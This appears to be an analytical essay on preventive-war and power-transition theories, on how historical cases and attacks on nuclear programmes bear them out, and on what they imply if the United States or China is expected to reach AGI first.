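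Levy argues that weak states rarely start preventive wars because a state that would probably lose now gains little by attacking. A state with an enormous advantage over a small but growing rival also has little reason to attack, because it is not yet in danger. The motive for preventive war should therefore be strongest in states that have a good chance of winning now but expect that chance to shrink.

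In a 2011 article, Levy could not think of a war that the preventive motive alone had been sufficient to cause. Governments that want war for other reasons may also cite the preventive motive. Van Evera reports that in 1939 Hitler relied largely on window arguments to win over sceptical generals who might otherwise have plotted against the war. This is good evidence that the generals found these arguments persuasive, but weaker evidence of Hitler's own reasons.

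Levy also distinguishes gradual shifts from sudden ones. Counts of soldiers, factories and people capture slow growth fairly well, but they miss an arms deal, a finished railway or a technological breakthrough. Even a limited gain can provoke an attack if it takes the rival across a threshold such as acquiring nuclear weapons. Levy considers it an open question which kinds of shift frighten governments most, and the formal models do not help answer it because they represent power as a single quantity.

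In *The Peril of Peaking Powers*, Michael Beckley (2023) argues that a rising state whose growth has stalled is likely to become more assertive abroad, because the long boom raised its ambitions and the slowdown now threatens them. This suggests an answer to Copeland's objection. The challenger attacks when it no longer expects to gain by waiting, and by then it is, in Copeland's terms, a declining state.

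### Where the theories conflict

| Theory | Who starts the war | Timing | Role of dissatisfaction | Role of expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Evera | Usually the declining state; sometimes a riser that fears attack | Before the window closes | Secondary, though windows are safer between states with few disputes | Central, and often mistaken |
| Copeland | The dominant but declining military power; with only two great powers, sometimes an equal or weaker one | When decline looks deep and inevitable | Not needed; fear for security is enough | Central, and rational |
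| Organski and Kugler | The dissatisfied challenger | Near parity, possibly after overtaking | Necessary | Small; the actual balance matters most |
| Levy | A declining state that can still win | Before the shift is complete | Adds to the motive if it makes a later war likely | Central, but one cause among several |
| Beckley | A rising state whose growth has stalled | After the boom ends | Ambitions from the boom go unmet | Leaders fear that growth will not return |

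Organski and Copeland disagree most sharply about a large lead in power. Organski considers it the best guarantee of peace, but Copeland thinks it makes a state more capable of starting a major war, and that such a state is dangerous if it expects to lose its lead. They also disagree about equality. Organski thinks it is dangerous when the challenger is dissatisfied, whereas Copeland thinks a declining state with several equals is too exposed to the others to attack one of them.

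The value of concessions depends on what causes the war. If the challenger's dissatisfaction causes it, the leading state may be able to prevent war by giving the challenger more influence. If the leading state's fear of decline causes it, such concessions may hasten that decline. The rising state would then have to reassure the leading state, but it has difficulty making its reassurances believable.

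One war can fit more than one theory, because a state can be gaining on one rival while losing ground to another. By 1914 Germany had overtaken Britain, as Organski's theory requires. Its military leaders also feared that by 1917 they might no longer be able to win a war against both Russia and France, as Copeland's theory requires.

### If one country is expected to reach AGI first

If governments expect the United States to reach AGI first, Van Evera's theory implies that China faces a window of vulnerability. China would have reasons to attack, to take bigger risks in disputes such as Taiwan, and to distrust any American promise not to exploit the lead, while the United States would have reasons to avoid a clash until it is stronger. Under Copeland's theory, if the world now has only two great powers, a China that thought its decline would be deep and inevitable might start a crisis or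 a war despite being weaker. If there are several, China would need a military lead that it does not have. By Levy's reasoning, a Chinese attack is also less likely because weaker states seldom expect to win. Organski's theory leads to nearly the opposite conclusion from Van Evera's, because AGI would move the United States further from parity and so eventually make the world safer, although a dissatisfied China already close to parity might fight before then. Beckley's argument implies that the danger grows if Chinese leaders conclude that their country's rise is over.

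If governments expect China to reach AGI first, the United States closely fits Copeland's description of the strongest military power facing a loss that might be permanent. In his theory, it would probably try containment or a crisis first, and turn to war if those seemed unable to stop the decline. Van Evera and Levy would also look for the preventive motive in Washington, and by Van Evera's argument China has reason to hide both its progress and its aims. In Organski's theory, China is the more likely attacker if it is still dissatisfied as it draws level, so American restraint would not be enough to keep the peace. If Beckley is right, a China that is still gaining is less cause for alarm. Levy points out that two states can both have a preventive motive if at least one of them misjudges the trend, and in a secretive race each government might believe the other was ahead. Van Evera argued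 in 1999 that windows nearly vanish when each side can destroy the other even after a surprise attack. If he is right, AGI would open a real window between the two countries only if it threatened that ability, but a false belief that it was about to do so could be just as dangerous.

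## What the history of great-power conflict shows

In *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler tested whether great powers fight more often when one is overtaking the other. They divided the years from about 1860 to 1975 into periods of roughly two decades and measured each power's strength by its national product. They counted only four very large wars: the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. They compared twenty pairs of the strongest states, which they called contenders, counting a pair again in each new period. One state overtook the other in ten of the pairs, and five of those ten went to war. The other ten pairs stayed at peace.

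Twenty comparisons is a small sample, and the five pairs that fought did so in fewer than five wars. Several contenders fight one another in a world war, so a single decision in Berlin can account for several of the cases that confirm the theory. Organski and Kugler also found no significant link between overtaking and war among the great powers as a whole. They thought this was because only the leading states fight over who runs the international order.

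### Pairs of states that changed places

The Dutch researchers Henk Houweling and Jan Siccama had serious objections to this procedure and repeated the test with other data. In *Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (1988), they found that the link held for all major powers as well as for the strongest few. In *Escalation to world war* (1992), they give the underlying counts. They split 1816 to 1975 into eight periods, most about twenty years long, and sorted the pairs of major powers in each period by whether one passed the other in power. Pairs in which neither passed the other counted as unequal if their shares of power ever differed by 20 percent or more.

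| Pair of major powers | All major powers: pairs that fought | Three or four strongest: pairs that fought |
|---|---|---|
| One overtook the other | 12 of 26 (46%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| Clearly unequal | 17 of 75 (23%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Roughly equal, no overtaking | 4 of 18 (22%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |

War was about twice as common among pairs in which one state overtook the other, but more than half of those pairs stayed at peace. About half of all the pairs that fought were clearly unequal, because unequal pairs, though they fought less often, were much more numerous. Equal pairs in which neither state overtook the other seem to have been no more likely to fight than unequal pairs, which weighs against the view that parity itself is the danger.

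Houweling and Siccama's method counts an overtaking and a war as connected if they fall in the same period, so the war may have come first and caused the overtaking. They call their design "rather primitive" and say that no general theory specifies how long a state should take to react. They also treat a state that becomes a major power as having immediately overtaken every weaker major power. China joined their list in 1950 and fought Britain in Korea soon afterwards. Both appear among the states whose transitions and wars coincided, although neither had actually overtaken the other that year.

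Charles Doran, an American political scientist, proposed a measure that comes closer to what governments expect. He looked for "critical points", when a state's share of power peaks, bottoms out, or begins to grow faster or more slowly. At such a point, leaders who have relied on the old trend discover that it no longer holds. When Houweling and Siccama applied his dates to the strongest powers, all 11 cases of war followed a critical point, while nine other critical points passed without war. In *Power Transitions and Critical Points as Predictors of Great Power War* (1991), Houweling and Siccama pointed out that Doran had since changed several of his dates, and that the changes made the link with war stronger. Researchers can also identify critical points from the whole curve, whereas a minister in 1910 could not be sure that a trend had changed.

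### Allison's sixteen cases

The best-known statistic on this subject comes from *Destined for War* (2017), in which the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison identified 16 cases over the past 500 years of a rising power threatening to displace a ruling one, and counted 12 that ended in war. He calls the danger the "Thucydides Trap", after the Greek historian's remark that the growth of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta made war between them inevitable. The four peaceful cases are Spain's rise past Portugal in the late fifteenth century, the American rise past Britain, the Cold War, and the rise of Germany within Europe since 1990.

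Allison classified his cases by historical judgement, and critics have disputed many of his classifications. He treats the Crimean War as a clash with a rising Russia, although Russia was falling behind Britain and France industrially and the war exposed how far behind it was. He also treats Japan in 1941 as a rising power, although it was nowhere near overtaking the United States. The same objection applies to some of the peaceful cases, such as the Cold War, since the Soviet economy never came close to matching the American one. Joseph Nye, a colleague of Allison's at Harvard, objected that it is unclear what counts as a single case. Britain let Prussia build a powerful German empire in the nineteenth century and fought that empire in 1914, which could be counted as one case or two.

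Some of Allison's cases also last for half a century or more, and two great powers that share a continent for that long may well fight at some point whether or not one is overtaking the other. To estimate how much the transition added to the risk of war, he would need to compare his cases with similar pairs of states, over similar lengths of time, in which neither was gaining on the other. He has no such comparison group, though Houweling and Siccama do.

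Selection bias is a deeper problem. Wars leave archives, memoirs and debate about their causes, so historians looking for dangerous transitions easily find those that ended in war. Peaceful transitions leave less evidence and are easier to miss. If a wider search found eight peaceful transitions that Allison had missed, the share ending in war would fall from three quarters to half.

Selection can also make shifts in power look safer than they are. Debs and Monteiro's work on military investment suggests that a government may limit its growth in power if it fears that growing more would provoke an attack. The historical record then includes fewer of the most provocative shifts, because governments avoided them.

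### Measuring the fear of decline

None of these counts measures what leaders expected. Leaders can fail to foresee that their state will be overtaken, or fear a decline that never happens. In *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, Lemke (2003) tried to measure the motive directly. He defined it in a way he could apply to data on many states, checked how often it was present when wars broke out, and estimated its effect on the probability of war. It was often present, but it had no consistent effect.

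One would expect this combination if fears of decline are common in peacetime too. But it might also result from how these studies measure power. Levy objects that they combine soldiers, industry and population in a single index. He recommends testing each separately, because governments fear different things. In the mid-1930s France worried most about the German army, and Britain about German aircraft. An index that averages the two would capture neither fear well. It would also miss sudden gains, such as Russia's completion of the trans-Siberian railway in 1904.

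Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, got a different result by using forecasts of states' power instead of observed power. They built a statistical model to make these forecasts, then used them to estimate each state's chance of winning a later war against another. When a state's expected chance of winning later went up, the other state became more likely to start a war against it. This supports the theory more directly than any count of transitions, because it tests whether an expected shift leads to an attack. But the model's forecasts are only a proxy for what ministers believed, and war can remain unlikely even when an expected shift raises its probability, since most pairs of states do not fight in most years.

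In *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, Lindley (2006) examined the 79 interstate wars from 1816 to 1997 that caused more than a thousand battle casualties. He classed a war as preemptive or preventive if a state that accepted the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. By this rule and some variations on it, such wars made up 19 to 33 percent of the total, with a best estimate of 29 percent. The share was higher after 1945 than in the nineteenth century.

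Lindley's data do not record how imminent the threat was, so he cannot separate preventive from preemptive wars. His rule also leaves out any attacker that both feared decline and wanted to overturn the existing order, which is how many historians see Germany in 1914. He found that the attackers he did count had, on average, less than half the power of the states they attacked. That seems to contradict Levy's argument that weak states rarely start preventive wars, but some of these wars may have been preemptive, since a weak state that expects an assault within days may attack first even if it is likely to lose.

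Lindley's 29 percent is a share of wars, so it does not show how often a feared decline ends in war. If, for example, governments feared a serious decline 200 times and went to war because of it 20 times, while 60 other wars had nothing to do with decline, a quarter of all wars would be preventive, but only a tenth of the fears would have led to war.

### Germany in 1914

Defenders of the theory cite Germany most often, because its leaders discussed the idea openly. On 8 December 1912, the Kaiser met his military chiefs during a crisis in the Balkans. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, said that he considered war unavoidable and that the sooner it came the better. He thought the army's window of opportunity was closing. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz asked for another eighteen months because the navy was not ready.

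Russia's recovery after its defeat by Japan in 1905 worsened the German army's fears. A new programme was due to enlarge the Russian peacetime army by more than 400,000 men by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that would carry it to the German border faster. The German war plan depended on defeating France before Russia could mobilise. The foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, later recalled that in the spring of 1914 Moltke told him Russia would finish arming in two or three years and Germany would then be unable to cope. Moltke asked him to steer policy towards an early war, and Jagow refused. In 1918 Bethmann Hollweg, by then out of office, conceded in private that the war had in a certain sense been preventive.

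Levy, following the historian Fritz Fischer, holds that German leaders wanted war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, so that Russia would take the blame. Many historians think Fischer overstated how deliberately Germany sought a war. Part of the evidence also dates from after the war, when the men who had lost it had reason to describe it as forced on them. Moltke's talk of fighting soon is a weak explanation for why war came in 1914, because he had been talking that way for years. In the summer of 1914 there was also an assassination in Sarajevo, an Austrian government that wanted to crush Serbia, and a German promise to support Austria.

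In "Better Now Than Later" (2014), the political scientist Jack Snyder points out that all the continental great powers judged 1914 a favourable moment to fight and were pessimistic about waiting. This is puzzling because if one side's prospects are getting worse, the other's should be getting better, so at least one side should have preferred to wait. By the theory, Russia should have, because its army would be much stronger in 1917.

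Part of the answer is that the governments were worried about different things. Germany worried about the Russian army, while Austria-Hungary worried about Serbia, which had nearly doubled its territory in the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913. France had just lengthened military service to three years and was unsure the law would survive the left's victory in the 1914 elections. French leaders also worried that a stronger Russia would need France less. Russia had given way in earlier Balkan crises and believed it could not do so again without losing its position there. For the moment, it was sure of French support. All of these fears could be sincere, and several could be partly correct, but a single figure for relative power, like the one in the bargaining model, cannot show them all at once.

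### The United States and the Soviet bomb

The United States faced a starker shift in power after 1945 and did not attack. It had the only atomic bombs until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. NSC-68, an April 1950 policy review for President Truman, forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 200 bombs by mid-1954, enough to do grave damage in a surprise attack. Later estimates put the true figure at about 150, against some 1,700 American weapons. The forecast was much more accurate than the later one about Soviet missiles.

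Some Americans argued for preventive war, as the theory predicts. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, called publicly for a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the government disowned his speech. A few days later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, after he told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. Truman declared that such wars were "weapons of dictators, not of free democratic countries like the United States", as the Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* recounts. NSC-68 called the idea "repugnant to many Americans".

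Military doubts also weighed against a preventive war. NSC-68 concluded that an atomic attack would not by itself force the Soviet government to surrender, and that the Soviet army could still occupy most of Europe and Asia. In the bargaining model's terms, the expected shift in power was large, but a war would have been costly and might not have stopped it. It is hard to tell from the public statements whether principle or military doubt mattered more, since a president who rejected an attack on military grounds would still have wanted credit for rejecting it on principle.

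The historian Marc Trachtenberg showed in "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988), a study of the years 1949 to 1954, that officials in the U.S. government seriously considered preventive war against the Soviet Union. Eisenhower took up the question again after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, and in 1953 he worried that the cost of endless deterrence might drive the country to war. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff raised the possibility of deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet threat grew too great. Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, objected that this would violate American principles. Around the turn of 1955, Eisenhower approved a policy that rejected preventive war and any act meant to provoke war.

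Trachtenberg also found that the shifting balance affected the risks the United States took in Korea, although it never launched a preventive attack. Its leaders were cautious after China intervened in late 1950, partly because they thought they were too weak for a general war. By 1953, after a huge rearmament, they were more willing to threaten escalation.

### States that did not jump

Richard Ned Lebow's *Windows of opportunity* (1984) argues that states often do not attack when they have a temporary military advantage. American restraint after 1945 fits this view, as does Germany's in 1905. Japan had just beaten Russia, revolution had broken out in Russian cities, and France had no ally that could help it on land. Germany would probably never again have such good odds in a European war. Instead of attacking, it pressed France over Morocco and accepted an international conference, then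 went to war nine years later on worse terms.

One reply is that Lebow's cases mix up two situations. In 1905 Germany had an excellent opportunity for war, but its leaders did not yet fear Russia's recovery. By 1914 the opportunity was worse, but they were much more afraid. Levy cites psychological research suggesting that people take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, which would explain why leaders are more likely to act when a window is closing than when it is wide open. This reply defends the theory but makes it less useful for prediction, because one cannot predict war from the military balance without also knowing what leaders feared.

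Van Evera argues that windows have effects besides preventive attack, which suggests a second reply to Lebow. Trachtenberg's account of Korea is evidence that windows also change the risks governments take. Lebow's finding is therefore evidence against the claim that windows regularly lead to deliberate attacks, but much weaker evidence against the claim that they make crises worse.

Britain held back in the 1930s for a different reason. Germany was plainly rearming, and Britain and France could have resisted by force when it sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936. Levy reports that British leaders expected the German advantage to be temporary, so they chose to appease Hitler while they rearmed. Scott Silverstone, another political scientist, adds that British leaders also feared even a successful war would leave behind an order that other countries regarded as illegitimate.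 Germany, the rising state, started a war anyway in 1939. The episode would therefore count as a power transition that ended in war, but not as a preventive war.

In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow uses a data set of wars since 1648 to argue that rising, great and dominant powers fought mainly over their standing among other states and seldom mainly over security. He concludes that the evidence gives no support to power transition theory or to rationalist theories of war. This conclusion depends heavily on how he assigns a principal motive to each war. In 1914, for example, Germany wanted to prop up its ally, keep its rank and forestall Russia, and choosing one of these as the main motive means discarding the other two.

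### How often decline leads to war, and when

Historians cannot say how often a feared decline leads to war, because they have no list of all the declines that governments have feared, including those that led to nothing. The nearest figure comes from Houweling and Siccama, who found that just under half of overtakings among major powers coincided with war within about two decades. The rate for feared declines is probably lower, because governments worry about many shifts that never become overtakings and because many of the wars counted had other causes. Bell and Johnson's result gives good reason to think that an expected shift raises the risk of war, but the record does not support treating war as the usual outcome.

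Preventive wars may be uncommon partly because few shifts in power are severe enough to cause them. Monteiro and Debs (2018) observe in *An Economic Theory of War* that economic shifts both large and rapid are "exceedingly rare", and the bargaining model predicts war only when a shift is too large and fast for the two sides to offset with concessions as it happens. Leaders may also have more urgent worries. In *The Preemptive Paradox*, a dissertation on how great powers deal with rising ones, Treistman argues that great powers rarely act early because an aspiring power poses little threat yet, whereas an established rival can hurt them now.

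Political systems may matter too. Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, argued that declining authoritarian leaders had preferred preventive war and that no democracy had ever started one. Levy considers this too strong. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a counterexample, though Iraq was far weaker than the United States. No democracy has started a preventive war against a rival of comparable strength, but few declining democracies have faced such a rival, so their restraint could be due as much to circumstances as to their institutions.

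The cases that ended in war had some things in common. Germany's leaders in 1914 expected a large shift in power that would be hard to reverse, and they expected it by a particular date. They believed they could win a war if it came soon, and their war plan would soon stop working. They also had an ally in a dispute that could not be put off. The United States in 1950 also expected a shift by a particular date, but it doubted that an attack would end the threat, and it had allies and a far larger economy, so it could respond to the Soviet bomb in other ways.

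Nuclear weapons are the hardest condition to judge. Organski held that they did not deter war. Houweling and Siccama found that, among the strongest powers, 14 of the 20 states involved in a power transition in a given period fought another top power. Of the six that did not, three were the United States, the Soviet Union and China between 1966 and 1975, all in relationships of nuclear deterrence. Three cases from one decade cannot settle whether nuclear weapons deter war, and the great powers have not fought each other since.

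## Attacks on nuclear programmes as a precedent

An AGI project is more like a nuclear weapons programme than like the gradual rise of a great power. Outsiders expect an unfinished project of either kind to shift power abruptly if it succeeds, and they can try to guess when that will be. Both also depend on particular sites and equipment, so an attacker can hope to stop them without conquering the country. When one great power overtakes another, the change usually takes decades, and no attacker could halt it by destroying a few buildings.

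Historians have also identified many of the occasions when a government seriously considered attacking a nuclear programme but held back, as well as the attacks themselves. They lack a comparable list for the wider set of cases in which states feared decline.

### Which programmes drew attacks

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, compiled the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, describes the main ones, including these:

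| Target | Potential attacker | Years | What the potential attacker did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (a plant in occupied Norway) | Britain and its allies | 1942–1944 | Raided and bombed it; one air raid set production back a few months |
| China | United States | Early 1960s | Considered an attack, then held back |
| Israel | Egypt | 1967 | Planned to destroy the main site, then held back |
| South Africa | Soviet Union | 1970s | Asked for American help, got none and held back |
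| Iraq | Iran | 1980 | Bombed the Osirak reactor, with minor damage |
| Iraq | Israel | 1981 | Destroyed the same reactor |
| Pakistan | India | 1982–1987 | Considered an attack several times and once approved a plan |
| Iran | Iraq | 1984–1988 | Repeatedly bombed an unfinished power plant |
| Iraq | United States | 1991 | Bombed many sites, but did not know about some others |
| North Korea | United States | 1994 | Considered an attack, then reached a diplomatic bargain |

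By one count, there were 16 attacks on nuclear programmes up to 2007, most of them in wars already under way. A government already at war takes on little extra risk or expense by bombing one more target, so these raids are weak evidence of what a government at peace would do. Israel's strikes on Iraq in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor in 2007 are the clearest examples of peacetime attacks before 2025.

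Fuhrmann and Kreps found that past violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the target country, and diverging foreign policy interests each made an attack, or serious consideration of one, more likely. The estimated effect of past conflict is nearly three times its standard error. Fox and colleagues (2020) got the same figure when they reran the original data and code, which confirms the arithmetic but not the classification of the cases.

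In the statistical analysis, neither the prospect of retaliation nor that of international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. But Indian officials said that fear of condemnation was one reason they did not attack Pakistan's enrichment plant. George W. Bush wrote that he refused an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian reactor because an unannounced attack on a sovereign country would cause "severe blowback". Israel then bombed it. With so few cases, a statistical test can easily miss a real effect. Fuhrmann still thinks that what an attacker stands to lose and its chance of success matter, although many such factors were not statistically significant.

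### Why a watching state waits

Hostility and autocracy help to explain which programmes are at risk of attack, but they change too slowly to explain much about when attacks happen. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models the timing. In the model, one state works on a bomb in two stages while a rival watches with imperfect intelligence. The model assumes that the two states cannot make a deal to stop the programme, so the developer gains nothing by holding back and keeps investing.

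By waiting, the watching state postpones the losses of a war and may learn that the programme is still in its first stage, in which case it can keep waiting. But it risks the other state getting the bomb first. It therefore attacks when it learns that the programme has reached the second stage, provided that, as in Powell's model, the shift in power would be large enough relative to the losses from a war.

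A state that receives no intelligence about a rival's bomb programme should grow more suspicious over time. Suppose Belmor starts a programme, with a one-in-five chance each year of completing the first stage and, after that, the same chance of completing the second. It can complete both in one year, and everyone would know at once if it had a bomb. If Arvany sees no bomb and learns nothing else, it should put the chance that Belmor is in the second stage at 17 percent after one year, 38 percent after three and 50 percent after five. At some point it may attack on suspicion alone. If it attacked after five years, there would be an even chance that the programme was still in its first stage, in which case Bas and Coe would call the attack a "mistaken" preventive war.

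Two of their results bear on policy. Making a programme much slower generally leads the watching state to wait longer, which can make the programme more likely to succeed. Better monitoring reduces mistaken wars, but if monitoring is initially poor, improving it can also help the developer, because the watching state more often learns that the programme is at an early stage and relaxes.

To test the theory, Bas and Coe counted a programme as close to success when American intelligence estimated that the bomb was at most four years away. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, an attack was about 6 percent likely in such cases and 1.9 percent likely when the bomb seemed further off. Governments were also more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when the bomb seemed close. This supports the idea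 that governments wait until a programme is close to success, but most programmes that seemed close were still not attacked. Israel's strikes on Iraq and Syria also fit the theory poorly, because Bas and Coe class both programmes as far from success, since neither country had finished building the reactor it needed.

### China, 1964

In the early 1960s, American officials expected China to become the fifth nuclear power, which deeply worried President Kennedy. His government considered options ranging from sabotage by agents from Taiwan to nuclear strikes. In 1963 his envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting against the programme and got no encouragement. By 1964, State Department planners doubted that a small Chinese arsenal would change the balance of power much, and thought an attack would only delay the programme. In September, President Johnson's advisers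 advised against an unprovoked strike. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

The United States and China have not fought a war since China's first nuclear test in 1964, and Richard Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after it. His government accepted a shift in power that Kennedy's had thought might justify a war. But China was still far weaker than the United States at the time of the test, so the case is weaker evidence about a shift that would make the rival the stronger power.

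### Osirak, 1981

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was open to international inspection. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would have used the reactor to make several bombs and that another Holocaust would have followed. The UN Security Council, including the United States, condemned the attack, but no wider war followed.

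Those who consider the strike a success say it may have kept Iraq from having a bomb by the 1991 Gulf War. Reiter doubts this in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons. French engineers and international inspectors would also have made it hard to divert material unnoticed.

After the strike, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret, at sites that foreign governments knew much less about, and its programme grew from hundreds of employees to thousands. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on newer Iraqi sources, concluded that the attack set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, though it also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. Ten years later, Iraq was close enough to a bomb that Bas and Coe assume it would have acquired one if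 not for the Gulf War. The strike probably delayed Iraq on one route to a bomb, but it also seems to have made Saddam more determined to get one by another route.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, had damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Journalists and researchers generally attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially claimed it. By most accounts, the United States acted partly to persuade Israel that it did not need to bomb Iran.

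Independent analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about a thousand of its roughly nine thousand centrifuges. Officials in the Obama administration thought the wider campaign of sabotage had set the programme back by 18 months to two years. Sceptics pointed out that Iran's output of enriched uranium recovered quickly and kept rising, which suggests a delay of months at most. The larger estimate came from people who had reason to think well of the operation, and nobody outside the Iranian programme can say how fast it would have grown without the sabotage.

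Iran went on to install many more centrifuges. It accepted limits on them in the 2015 nuclear agreement in return for sanctions relief, but the United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018. In April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz that Iran blamed on Israel, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, close to the level used in weapons.

### Iran since June 2025

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimated that by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Israel attacked on 13 June, two days before Iranian and American negotiators were due to meet, hitting nuclear sites and killing military commanders and nuclear scientists. It called the attack preemptive and said that Iran could soon have a nuclear weapon. American intelligence officials had told Congress in March that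 Iran was not building one. American aircraft bombed Iran's three main nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later.

Donald Trump said at once that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, the director of the CIA said rebuilding would take years, and in July the Pentagon estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching again within months. These estimates partly measure different things. An enrichment plant may take years to replace, but a country that still has its enriched uranium and scientists may need much less time to make a crude weapon. Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors in July, so they could not confirm where the uranium was.

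Despite the delay, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. They struck far more than nuclear sites and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated by choking off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a consequence that Fuhrmann had said years earlier American officials would have to weigh. When a ceasefire came in April, the enriched uranium was still in dispute.

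### What the cases have in common

None of the countries whose programmes the United States or Israel bombed had nuclear weapons. Governments have considered attacking nuclear-armed states, as the Soviet Union did with China in 1969 and some Americans did with the Soviet Union in the early Cold War, but they held back. The nearest exception was in 1991, when Iraq, already under American bombardment, fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor and missed.

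The attackers were also usually much stronger than their targets, or had a much stronger ally. Schub (2017) argues in *Unfair Fights* that, in general, an expected shift in power is more likely to cause preventive conflict when the two states start further apart in power, and that shifts that bring a rising state up to parity are not especially dangerous. This is nearly the opposite of Organski's view, and it conflicts with Levy's argument that a state with an enormous lead has little reason to attack.

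The peacetime strikes that succeeded had very few targets. Iraq's nuclear programme in 1981 and Syria's in 2007 each depended on one main facility. Fuhrmann listed six facilities in Iran that an attacker would probably have to destroy, and therefore doubted that the earlier successes could be repeated there.

Attacks on their own delayed nuclear programmes more often than they ended them. The most effective strikes came long before the target was close to a bomb, when an attack is also hardest to justify in law. Germany's programme ended with the country's defeat, and Iraq's ended with defeat in 1991 followed by years of intrusive inspections. Syria is the strongest example of a strike ending a programme, since the reactor was never rebuilt, but Syria had foreign help with the reactor and was soon fighting a civil war.

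### How an AI project differs as a target

Proponents of MAIM have compared MAIM to American action against Iran. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the largest data centres are exposed because they are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground easily. In that respect they are more like Osirak than like Iran's buried plants. But unlike a single reactor, frontier AI development in the United States is spread across several competing companies, each with more than one site, so an attacker who stopped one company would leave the others running.

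A civilian purpose has not protected nuclear sites. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor, and the plant that Iraq bombed at Bushehr was meant to produce electricity. Inspections did not reassure Israel, because a reactor could in principle serve both civilian and military purposes and Israel assumed the worst. These uses overlap much more in AI. The computers that train a new model can also serve paying customers, so an attack would damage ordinary businesses, possibly including some in the attacker's own country or its allies'. An outsider would also find it harder to tell a dangerous project from a commercial one.

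Unlike enriched uranium, a trained model is a set of files that can be copied. If a developer keeps copies elsewhere, destroying the data centre where it trained the model does not destroy the model, although the developer still loses computing power and time. A rival that is behind could also steal the finished model, an option Israel did not have with Osirak. Even so, a short delay may matter more than it did in the nuclear cases, because a state that is only a few months behind could take the lead by setting its rival back half a year.

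**No visible test.** The world learned that China had the bomb when China tested it, and Bas and Coe assume that everyone learns of success immediately. AGI could arrive without any such public event. Companies advertise their best products, but they can also keep a model to themselves, and experts would disagree about whether it qualified as AGI. In the example above, suppose that Arvany could not tell whether Belmor had finished. After five years without news, there would be about a one-third chance each that Belmor was still in the first stage, was in the second, or already had the weapon. An attack would be premature in the first case and too late in the third. A government might conclude that it should strike early, or that it had no idea when to strike.

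**Leading states that already have nuclear weapons.** The United States and China could each answer an attack with a nuclear strike, unlike Iraq, Syria and Iran. They are also much closer in strength than most of the pairs of states in past nuclear cases. The closest parallel among nuclear-armed states is from 1969, when Soviet leaders seriously considered attacking China but did not. China had first tested a nuclear weapon five years earlier, and its forces could have done far less damage in return than the United States or China could do today.

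## How large a shift in power AGI is expected to bring

Many writers on AGI expect it to shift the balance of power far more than American planners in 1964 expected China's first bomb to. How much a government should fear coming second depends on how large, sudden, lasting and likely the shift is, and writers disagree about all four.

### The size of the advantage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure all at once. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would upset the nuclear balance and have its rivals at its mercy, which is close to a decisive strategic advantage. They think superintelligence could produce either, because it would speed up all later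 military research. They also expect economic power to shift. If AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a country's output will depend less on its population and more on how many advanced chips it has to run them.

The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, accepts that AGI would make an army stronger but thinks the gain is easy to exaggerate. Armies try to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would lose some of the time. When Germany conquered France in 1940, the French and British could have encircled the attacking army if their generals had understood the plan sooner. AGI might have picked the same plan as the best gamble available, and it could still have failed. Armies also develop countermeasures to successful weapons. In Ukraine, both sides have invested in jamming and netting against drones. A state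 that wins its battles may still not get what it wants. The United States had more than enough military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the form of government it preferred.

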